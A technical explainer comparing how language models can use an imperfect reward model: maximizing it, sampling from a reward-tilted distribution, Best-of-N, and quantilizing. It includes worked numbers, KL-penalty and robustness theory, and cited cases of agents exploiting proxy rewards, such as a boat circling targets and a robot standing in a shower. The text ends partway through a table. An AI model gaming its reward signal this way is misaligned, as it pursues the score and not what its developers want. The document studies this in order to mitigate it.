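# Sampling from a reward-tilted distribution versus maximizing reward

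## Two ways to use an imperfect reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and generates text by sampling from that distribution. Developers usually want better text than this produces, so they often train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score meant to measure the output's quality. They can then search for the output with the highest score, or they can sample from a reward-tilted distribution, in which an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times an exponential function of its score.

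Searching for the highest score tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates. Some researchers hope that sampling from a reward-tilted distribution, which favors high scores without maximizing them, will produce fewer of these outputs, but others disagree that it does.

### Where the score comes from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to build both models. A developer first trains a network on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then fine-tunes it on prompts paired with good answers. The result is the base model, p0, which many papers call the reference policy. For a given prompt, p0(y) is the probability that the base model produces output y. "Base" means only that the model is a starting point. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows for a base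 model that has already gone through an earlier round of preference training.

The reward model comes from comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change; the participant preferred the answer with Ramaphosa. From many such choices the developer fits a score r(y), usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

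1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

A lead of 2 points means y should win about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

The choices themselves are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known studies in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. The choices also reflect preferences that nobody meant to teach. According to the evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), people tend to favour longer answers and sycophantic ones, and training a language model on human preferences turns a slight skew towards length in the data into a pronounced one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the origin of such biases in the datasets behind widely used reward models. The South African example suggests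 how they enter the data. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged, and a single comparison isn't enough to tell which of these qualities led to the choice.

r is therefore only a proxy reward, the score that a developer can compute and optimize. The true reward is the quality the developer actually wants, which ordinarily nobody can compute. To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimized against a proxy while measuring the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern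 is called overoptimization, and also reward hacking in much of this literature.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same arrangement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because the gold model is itself a reward model, these experiments measure how well one reward model substitutes for another. For mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues used a firmer test, counting an output as good if its final answer was correct.

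A score can be accurate on average and still fail once somebody optimizes it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse at auctions. The highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth, and the reward model is likely to have overestimated the highest-scoring output. More candidates make the effect worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic as the pool of candidate actions grew. Liu and colleagues note that optimization also shifts probability onto outputs that were rare or absent among the training comparisons, and good accuracy on the old distribution is no evidence of accuracy on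 the new one.

### Selecting, reweighting and cutting off

The maximizer returns the output with the highest proxy reward:

y* = argmax r(y).

Seen as a distribution, it puts all its probability on a single text, or on several if they tie. Nobody can score every possible text, so developers approximate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward of what it writes. Best-of-N leaves the weights alone: it draws N outputs from the base model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Output y wins when no draw scores above r(y) and at least one draw reaches it. If no two outputs tie, the probability of returning y is therefore

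F(y)^N − (F(y) − p0(y))^N,

where F(y) is the base model's total probability for outputs that score r(y) or less. With N = 1 this is just p0(y), and as N grows Best-of-N approaches the maximizer.

The tilted distribution gives every output the probability

p(y) = p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(y) exp(λ r(y)).

Z is a sum over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilting strength λ says how much the score counts. At λ = 0 the base model comes back unchanged; at λ = 1 an output gains a factor of about 2.7 on another for each point by which it outscores it; very large values approach the maximizer. (Korbak and colleagues write β, and Liu and colleagues τ, for what is 1/λ here.)

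Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical for a real language model. Khalaf and colleagues note that choosing even the next token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation. One practical alternative is Soft Best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ r). *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews several such approximations and says that plain Best-of-N, with a limited number of draws, may not come close to the tilted distribution.

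A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size. It ranks outputs by proxy reward, goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and samples from that top slice in the original proportions. In the definition by Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*,

p(y) = p0(y) / q above the cut-off and 0 below it,

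and an output that straddles the cut-off takes whatever probability remains. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, for the case where the base distribution reflects what a human would be likely to do.

It helps to have a measure of how far each method departs from the base model. The probability ratio, p(y) / p0(y), concerns one output and gives the number of times likelier that output has become. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) sums up the whole distribution in one number,

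KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p0(y)),

which is the average of the log ratio over the outputs that the new distribution produces. It is zero when nothing has changed. For Best-of-N without ties it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, the formula that Gao and colleagues used; their largest run, with N = 60,000, comes to only about 10. The tilted distribution has a special standing on this scale, because it is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing

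E[r(y)] − (1/λ) KL.

No other distribution with the same KL divergence earns a higher expected proxy reward. The guarantee concerns the proxy alone.

The methods differ more clearly in how much they can multiply an output's probability under p0. A quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q. Best-of-N multiplies it by at most N, because an output can be selected only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N p0(y). Soft Best-of-N has the same limit for the same reason. The maximizer multiplies the probability of its chosen output y* by 1/p0(y*), which is a million if y* had a one-in-a-million chance under p0. Tilting multiplies an output's probability by exp(λ r(y)) / Z, so the limit depends on how large the scores can get.

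### An example with three outputs

Suppose that the base model can produce only three outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 6 | −10 |

A is an ordinary answer, B is a good one, and C might be a long, confident, flattering answer that is badly wrong. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 16 points. An ordinary test would hardly detect this error, since the reward model would misrank about one in 500 random pairs of outputs from the base model. The mean squared error under the base model, which Huang and colleagues use to measure reward quality, is 0.001 × 16², or 0.256.

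The base model's expected true reward is 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.188. The maximizer always returns C, so its expected true reward is −10.

The tilt at λ = 1 multiplies each base probability by the exponential of its proxy reward. The multipliers are 1 for A, 7.39 for B and 403 for C, which gives weights of 0.9, 0.732 and 0.403. Dividing by their sum, 2.035, gives probabilities of 0.442, 0.359 and 0.198, so the expected true reward is 0.359 × 2 − 0.198 × 10, or about −1.26. At λ = 0.5, the multiplier for C is about 20 and C's probability is 0.017. The expected true reward is then 0.28, slightly better than the base model's. At λ = 2, the multiplier for C is about 163,000, C's probability is 0.963, and the expected true reward is about −9.6.

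A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top tenth of the base distribution, which here is exactly B and C, and makes both ten times as likely. B's probability rises to 0.99 and C's to 0.01, so the expected true reward is 1.98 − 0.10 = 1.88.

Best-of-10 returns C if at least one of the ten draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.010. It returns A only if all ten draws are A, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.641, and the expected true reward is about 1.18. With a thousand draws, C appears at least once with probability 0.632, and the expected true reward drops to about −5.6.

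| Method | P(B) | P(C) | Ratio for C | KL | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 17 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 198 | 1.20 | 1.91 | −1.26 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 963 | 6.55 | 5.84 | −9.56 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 10 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 1.88 |
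| Best-of-10 | 0.641 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Best-of-1000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 632 | 4.56 | 4.53 | −5.59 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 6 | −10 |

(The KL figures for Best-of-N are lower than the formula gives, because repeated draws of the same output tie.)

The results depend on how much each method can raise the probability of C, the rare output. The quantilizer and Best-of-10 can raise it about tenfold, while the tilt at λ = 1 raises it 198-fold. Random sampling alone is not enough to prevent bad results. The tilt at λ = 2 samples randomly and gives every output some chance, but it does almost as badly as the maximizer. Best-of-10 does well even though it always picks the highest-scoring output in its pool. Soft Best-of-N with ten draws would keep C below 1% at any λ, because of the limit on draws rather than the soft choice among them.

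A policy can have a higher KL from the base model and still be less dangerous. In the table, the quantilizer has a KL of 2.30 and the tilt at λ = 1 has a KL of 1.20, but the quantilizer scores 1.88 and the tilt scores −1.26. KL is an average, so it can stay modest even when a single probability ratio is very large.

Tuning helps Best-of-N more than it helps the tilt. In this example, Best-of-N's true reward peaks at about 1.56 when N = 27 and is below the base model's from N = 164 on. The tilt's true reward peaks at about 0.29, near λ = 0.42. The tilt does worse because it responds to the size of C's score. If the reward model had given C a 60 instead of a 6, the quantilizer and Best-of-N would behave the same, but the tilt at λ = 0.5 would produce C almost every time. A developer with good reason to trust the size of the scores would consider this sensitivity a strength.

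The example is meant only to show this mechanism, and the quantilizer does well in it because its cut-off happens to fall right below B. With other numbers, the methods would rank differently. If C had a true reward of +10, the maximizer would get 10 and the quantilizer 2.08. If B and C each had a base probability of 0.05, the same quantilizer would get −4, worse than the untouched base model's −0.4. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer is the same as the maximizer.

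Carey proves a more general version of the point, in which the best method depends on what a developer can justifiably assume about the proxy's errors. He assumes that the proxy does not overstate the true reward by too much on average over the base distribution. If it also never understates the true reward by more than some fixed amount, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. If instead there is a fixed limit on how far it can overstate the true reward but none on how far it can understate it, either the maximizer or plain imitation of the base distribution gives the best guarantee.

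### Four positions

Researchers have defended four ways to use such a score. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence that updates the base model, which makes the tilted distribution the right target and maximizing a mistake even when the reward is perfect. Taylor would limit how many times likelier any output can become, which also limits the expected harm. According to MIRI's summary of her result, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1. Huang and colleagues argue for pessimism, which means counting an output's reward as lower where the estimate is less certain. Their algorithm does this with a chi-squared divergence penalty, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The case for maximizing can start from a calculation by Gao and colleagues. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward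 and noise are both normally distributed, expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy however hard anyone optimizes. Their own experiments did not meet this condition.

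## The case for treating reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues start from an objection to maximizing reward that applies even when the reward model has no errors. Suppose r measures quality perfectly and y* is the best possible output. A language model that maximizes expected reward will then produce y* every time, since any probability on a worse output lowers the average. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a bad result.

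### Collapse onto a few outputs

In practice, collapse produces repetitive and less fluent text. The forum version of the argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example in which a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many sentences would have received the full reward, and repeating the word added nothing, but the model still converged on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible. The objective didn't require this, since the base model restricted to sentences with "Paris" would have scored just as well, but it didn't favor that alternative either. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same tendency in planning tasks, where output diversity kept falling for as long as training included no KL penalty.

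Producing only y* may seem harmless if it is the best output, and Korbak and colleagues admit that a user may want only one translation or summary. They answer that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. One commenter on the forum post objected that the best action is not random, and that a developer who wants ten different drafts should put variety into the reward. A reply in the same discussion traced the disagreement to whether people want a language model to be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

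### From a KL penalty to the tilted distribution

The usual remedy for collapse is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write KL(p‖q) for the KL divergence of p from q. The developer then looks for the distribution p that maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − (1/λ) KL(p‖p0).

The tilted distribution solves this problem exactly, and the proof is short. Multiplying J by λ doesn't change which p is best, and λ r(y) is the logarithm of exp(λ r(y)), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

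λ J(p) = −Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / (p0(y) exp(λ r(y))) ].

The denominator equals Z pλ(y), where pλ is the tilted distribution. Substituting gives

λ J(p) = log Z − KL(p‖pλ).

Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The unique best choice is therefore p = pλ, where the objective equals (log Z)/λ. In the earlier example with three outputs, the tilt at λ = 1 had an expected proxy reward of 1.91 and a KL of 1.20. The difference, 0.71, is the logarithm of Z = 2.035.

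The last formula also shows that whenever training on the penalized objective increases J, it reduces the distance to pλ. Statisticians call this variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is too hard to compute. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because it matches this distribution. Maximizing reward without a divergence term gives degenerate results. Generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the penalized method's.

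The tilted distribution gives some probability to every output that the base model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the tilt at λ = 2 in the three-output example excludes no output but still returns C 96% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously argues that the reward term still pushes toward collapse, the penalty only opposes that push, and the outcome depends on careful tuning.

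A trained network may also fail to match the target distribution pλ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and a network that cannot represent pλ exactly. When λ is large, even a small advantage in validity outweighs any difference in closeness to the base model, so training drifts towards the valid answers the network can produce most reliably, which may be few. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models in both directions during training. A stronger penalty sharply reduced KL(p‖p0), the quantity in the objective, but KL(p0‖p) fell much more slowly. KL(p0‖p) is large when the trained model has dropped outputs that the base model produces. A low KL(p‖p0) is therefore weak evidence that the trained model has kept the base model's variety.

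According to Korbak and colleagues, one advantage of their view is that it separates two problems. A developer first chooses a target distribution and then finds a way to sample from it, by training or by filtering outputs, and can succeed at one step while failing at the other.

### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and rescales the result. The tilted distribution has this form, with p0(y) as the prior and exp(λ r(y)) as the likelihood. To make the reading literal, Korbak and colleagues draw on control as inference, a framework that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews. They introduce an event O, roughly "this output is good", with probability

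P(O | y) = exp(r(y)).

Bayes' rule then gives P(y | O) = p0(y) exp(r(y)) / Z, which is the tilt at λ = 1. The normalizing constant Z is the probability that a random output from the base model is good.

In their example, r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive. The tilted distribution is then the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A developer could sample from it by drawing texts from the base model and keeping each one with probability exp(r(y)). With such a score, λ = 1 is correct, and setting λ = 3 exaggerates the evidence.

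A probability cannot exceed 1, so r must never be positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) points out that any bounded reward can be shifted to satisfy this. Subtracting the highest score from all the scores leaves the tilt unchanged, because the common factor cancels, but it determines how probable O is given each output. In the three-output example at λ = 1, the probability of O is 100% for C, 1.8% for B and 0.25% for A. O occurs in about one of every 200 draws from the base model. Conditioning on an event with probability Z can multiply an output's probability by as much as 1/Z, and here C's probability is multiplied by that maximum, 198.

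*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes the wider framework. It shows that the framework's popular approximation can do badly even in basic problems, because it ignores how an agent's actions affect what the agent will later learn. The criticism has less force when a model writes one text and a fixed function scores it.

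### What λ can mean

Comparing two outputs removes Z from the formula:

log[p(y)/p(y′)] = log[p0(y)/p0(y′)] + λ (r(y) − r(y′)).

If we treat reward as evidence, λ is the weight of evidence in one point of reward, measured in log odds. In the example, C starts out 900 times less likely than A. At λ = 1, C's 6-point lead in reward multiplies its odds relative to A by 403, which is too little to overtake A. At λ = 2, the same lead is more than enough.

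λ can also stand for the inverse of the noise in the reward signal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, in which an annotator prefers the first output with probability σ(μ/s). Here μ is the difference in quality, s is the scale of the noise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If r measured quality itself, λ = 1/s would be the natural setting, and noisier judgements would call for a weaker tilt. But a Bradley–Terry score already comes in units of the noise. A developer who lowers λ because annotators are inconsistent may be discounting the same noise twice.

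Korbak and colleagues describe their coefficient, 1/λ here, as the amount of reward that justifies moving a given distance from the base model. This distance is measured in nats, the unit of KL under natural logarithms. At λ = 0.5, moving one nat requires a gain of 2 points of reward to be justified. That requirement can reflect what the developer wants, whereas the weight of evidence and the noise are matters of fact.

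When λ is a whole number, we can read it as the number of independent judges who must all approve y. If one judge approves y with probability exp(r(y)), then λ independent judges all approve it with probability exp(λ r(y)). A large λ is dangerous because running one reward model repeatedly doesn't give independent judgements, since every run shares the same mistakes. If the model overrates C, setting λ = 4 counts that error four times.

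### Whether exp(λ r) is a likelihood

Most reward models don't output the log probability that a text is good. They output Bradley–Terry scores, which only compare texts, so a developer who wants a likelihood must first choose something to compare with. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) counts an output as good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference output. The likelihood is then

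σ(r(y) − r(reference)),

and conditioning on "good" amounts to tilting by the logarithm of this quantity instead of by r.

The two likelihoods agree for outputs far below the reference and diverge above it. The exponential keeps growing, while σ levels off at 1, because an output that already beats the reference 98% of the time can improve by at most 2 percentage points. With B as the reference in the three-output example, the likelihoods are 0.12 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.98 for C, compared with 1, 7.39 and 403 under the exponential. The resulting probabilities are 0.680, 0.314 and 0.006. The expected true reward is 0.57, compared with −1.26 for the exponential tilt at λ = 1 with the same reward model.

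The exponential returns in a limiting case. If the reference is far better than anything the base model can write, σ is nearly exponential for every output, and the result approaches the tilt at λ = 1. In that limit, exp(r) is proportional to an output's small chance of beating the reference. The same distribution arises more naturally when a person picks one text from a very large pool of base-model samples and the odds between any two texts follow the Bradley–Terry model. Exponential tilting is therefore a defensible reading of preference scores, but only at λ = 1, and only if the scores are accurate for the rare texts at the top of the pool.

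Treating reward as evidence is demanding because it requires the distances between scores to be right, as well as their order. Best-of-N needs only the order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to pick out good responses needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that it must rank outputs correctly.

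A developer can tune λ without a likelihood, and statistics has a theory for doing so. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) multiplies a prior by the exponential of minus a loss, without requiring a probability model of the data, and argues that this is the only coherent way to update a prior using a loss. When the loss is −λr, this update gives the reward-tilted distribution. The theory does not determine λ, and *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) calls a reasonable choice crucial because the loss and the prior can be on entirely different scales.

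If λ is free, the argument cannot rule out maximizing reward, which is the limit of very large λ, so the case against maximizing has to rest on collapse alone. The guarantees of the statistical theory may not carry over either. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which uses the same update to generate altered inputs that explain a model's decisions, notes that the known guarantees concern the estimation of a parameter, and it claims none for the inputs it generates. The same problem arises for a language model's outputs, because the developer is choosing y, and no amount of data would reveal a "true" y.

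### The best reply to an adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, defend the penalized objective in a way that needs no likelihood. They imagine an adversary who sees the chosen distribution and then changes the rewards. Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from r(y), with a negative value for an increase. The adversary may make any change that satisfies

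Σ p0(y) exp(λ Δ(y)) ≤ 1.

(They write β for λ.) For any distribution p, the lowest expected reward the adversary can force is J(p), the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The tilted distribution maximizes J, so it has the highest worst-case expected reward.

The proof reuses the derivation above with Δ in place of r. The average of Δ under p, minus KL(p‖p0)/λ, is at most the logarithm of the sum in the constraint, divided by λ. The constraint makes that logarithm zero or negative, so the adversary can reduce the average score by at most KL(p‖p0)/λ. To achieve this maximum, the adversary subtracts (1/λ) log(p(y)/p0(y)) from each score, which most reduces the scores of the outputs whose probability rose most. Against the tilt at λ = 1 in the three-output example, this lowers C from 6 to 0.71 and B from 2 to 0.71, and raises A from 0 to 0.71. All three outputs now have the same score, so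 changing the distribution would not improve the average.

The constraint matters more than the theorem because it determines which errors the guarantee covers. The adversary cannot lower one score without raising another. With A and B unchanged, the sum is 0.999 + 0.001 exp(λ Δ(C)), and any cut to C pushes it above the limit of 1. At λ = 1, raising A and B by one point each lets the adversary lower C by up to 6.45 points. However much it raises the other scores, it cannot lower the score of y by more than (1/λ) log(1/p0(y)), which is 6.9 points for C at λ = 1.

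The reward model's error in the example, 16 points on C alone, lies well outside the set. More generally, the constraint excludes every case in which the reward model overrates the base model's outputs on average. Some of these cases are harmless. If all the scores are 3 points too high, the tilt stays the same and the guaranteed value drops by 3. A developer can also extend the guarantee to cover the error on C by accepting a lower guaranteed value, but at λ = 1 that value falls from 0.71 to about −8.4. The actual result of −1.26 is above this bound, but the bound is too low to be useful.

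A smaller λ enlarges the set. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. With a strong regularization penalty, the agent could withstand large cuts in reward, but its objective value was lower. The agent behaved almost deterministically when the penalty was weak, and could withstand only small cuts.

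Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a related result without a base model. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, and they show that its objective equals a worst case over a set of altered rewards. On four simulated control tasks, ordinary and maximum-entropy training both earned high normal reward, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst-case reward. That reward came from the set in the theorem, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't show whether real reward errors fall inside the set.

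Brekelmans and colleagues found that in the earlier analysis, which omits p0, the constraint becomes Σ exp(λ Δ(y)) ≤ 1. No single term can exceed 1, so the adversary can never lower a reward. Using KL from a uniform base distribution produces the same optimal behaviour, but the adversary's set then includes reductions. The robustness proved for a policy therefore depends partly on how the objective is written.

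### A correct posterior from a wrong likelihood

Bayes' rule combines a prior and a likelihood correctly, but it doesn't fix errors in either one. In the three-output example, the tilt at λ = 1 is an exact posterior, yet it does worse than the base model. Korbak and colleagues accept the premise of this objection, writing that a reward model is always a proxy, that language models can exploit its adversarial examples, and that disagreement among annotators makes the idea of a ground truth problematic. They also concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

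A reply in the discussion under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that a Bayesian shouldn't trust an imperfect one blindly, which is a reason to keep a prior. It adds that web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values. If that text is roughly what people want, the reward model only has to adjust it, and only needs to be accurate on similar text. The commenter who had called closeness to the original distribution "more of a hack" still saw a use for the penalty, which can keep the policy from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

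The reply is a good argument for a small λ if the base model can be trusted. It is a weaker argument for tilting in general, because even a moderate λ can lead the model to produce text that is rare under the base distribution, as it did with C at λ = 1.

Doubt about the reward model doesn't automatically weaken a Bayesian update. A Bayesian who is unsure of a likelihood averages over the possibilities. Suppose the developer thinks C is equally likely to deserve a score of 6 or −10. At λ = 1 the two likelihoods are 403 and nearly 0, so their average is about 202. C's probability falls only from 20% to 11%, although its expected score is now −2, below that of the ordinary answer A. The higher score dominates the average because the likelihood grows exponentially with the score. A developer who wants uncertainty to count heavily against C must therefore add a rule that Bayes' theorem doesn't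 supply.

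## The case for capping how much likelier any output can become

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one such rule. It caps every output's probability ratio, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the reward model is to be wrong about C.

### Hidden costs

Taylor divides what the developer wants into a known utility, which here is the proxy reward r(y), and a hidden cost c(y), which is never negative and which the developer can't compute. The true reward is r(y) − c(y). MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market. The known utility is the money it makes, and the hidden cost would include the damage from accidentally causing a market crash.

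The developer assumes only one thing about c, which is that the base distribution is tolerable. The expected hidden cost of sampling from the base model,

k = Σ p0(y) c(y),

is small enough to accept. If p0 imitates people, this amounts to assuming that people who attempt the task seldom do much harm of the sort that r leaves out.

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so no output becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Since c(y) is never negative,

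Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (p0(y)/q) c(y) = k/q.

That is the whole proof. It works without any knowledge of which outputs carry the cost.

In the three-output example, the hidden cost is 16 for C and zero for A and B, so k = 0.016. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns C 1% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.16, which is exactly the limit. It reaches the limit because all the cost falls on C, which it keeps, and only cost on outputs below the cut-off would be excluded.

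The same arithmetic applies to particular kinds of bad behaviour. MIRI imagines a system that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If this strategy comes up once in a million draws from the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. The bound also addresses an old objection to satisficers, agents that look for any action above some utility threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build one as an agent that samples from the base distribution.

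Nobody can list the top tenth of a language model's outputs, but a developer can draw 1,000 outputs, rank them by reward, and return one of the best 100 at random. On average, y appears 1,000 p0(y) times among the draws, and each appearance has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being returned. The probability of returning y is therefore at most 10 p0(y). This cap holds exactly, even though the procedure only approximates a quantilizer. Best-of-10, which draws ten outputs and returns the best one, is the smallest version of this procedure.

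### Why the quantilizer is optimal

If a developer wants a distribution p whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's for every possible cost function, then p has to obey the cap. Suppose p made some output y* more than 1/q times likelier than the base model p0 does, and the cost were 1/p0(y*) on y* and zero everywhere else. The base model's expected cost would be 1, while p's would be p(y*)/p0(y*), which is more than 1/q.

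The quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward possible under the cap. It gives the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. With q = 0.1 in the example, it gives C its maximum of 0.01 and B its maximum of 0.99, which leaves nothing for A. Best-of-10 stays within the same cap but sometimes returns A, so its expected proxy reward is lower.

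The result also has a reading in terms of an adversary. Let the adversary choose any hidden cost whose average under the base model is at most k. It does the most damage by putting the entire cost on the output whose probability rose by the largest factor, so the worst-case true reward is

E[r(y)] − k × (largest probability ratio).

For any given value of the largest ratio, a quantilizer makes the first term as high as possible, just as the tilted distribution does for a given KL divergence. Unlike the adversary of Brekelmans and colleagues, this adversary can cut C's score by 16 points without changing A's or B's, which is the error in the example. The quantilizer's guarantee covers this error, with a worst-case value of 1.88.

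Given the formula, a quantilizer chooses at random because, if it always returned one output, the ratio for that output would be one over its base probability. Carey points out that when the possible actions form a continuum, each action has a base probability of zero, and a method that always picks one has no lower bound on its performance. Methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations have this problem too.

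### Conditions for a useful guarantee

Some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, which may differ from the true reward. They prove that if any difference is possible, every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy) is at least half that of the worst agent. This is because every world has a counterpart where the true rewards are reversed but the errors make the observations identical, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. In their example, a house robot gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is wrong.

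Everitt and colleagues assume that the observed reward may be far from the true one, but only in a limited number of states. They allow for large errors because all their examples contain them. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. Under this assumption, they find that quantilizing can be more robust than maximizing when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states wrongly show the maximum reward, and the base distribution visits all states equally. A maximizer may go straight to one of the ten, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ends up in one of them at most 10% of the time.

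Taylor's assumption of a small average cost under the base distribution fits this picture. Her theorem also needs the hidden part of the reward to be only a cost, and Carey shows what happens when it isn't. If the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to g, the guaranteed value becomes

E[r(y)] − k/q − (1/q − 1) g.

At q = 0.01, each point of possible hidden gain lowers the guarantee by 99 points, because gains and costs that cancel in the base distribution may not cancel after selection. Suppose two actions are equally common, one with a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of 1,000. The average hidden cost, k, is then zero. If the second action has a slightly higher proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000. Carey proves that when hidden gains and costs are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

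This case may be realistic for an agent with wide influence. Ordinary human actions can have large effects far into the future that people can't foresee, and a sufficiently capable agent might be able to predict whether those effects will be good or bad. MIRI lists this among the situations in which Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly. The guarantee is more plausible for a narrower task where selection can at worst add harm, and where a person would either write each important consideration into the reward or respect it in the demonstrations.

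Doing somewhat better than the base distribution also has to be enough. If a task needs an action that people would take once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound allows a billionfold increase in expected harm. If all common actions score about the same, selection adds risk without improving the result. A quantilizer is most useful when some actions are both fairly common and much better than average.

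### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the idea on three games, each with a proxy reward that a learning agent could exploit.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | −1 per step until the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
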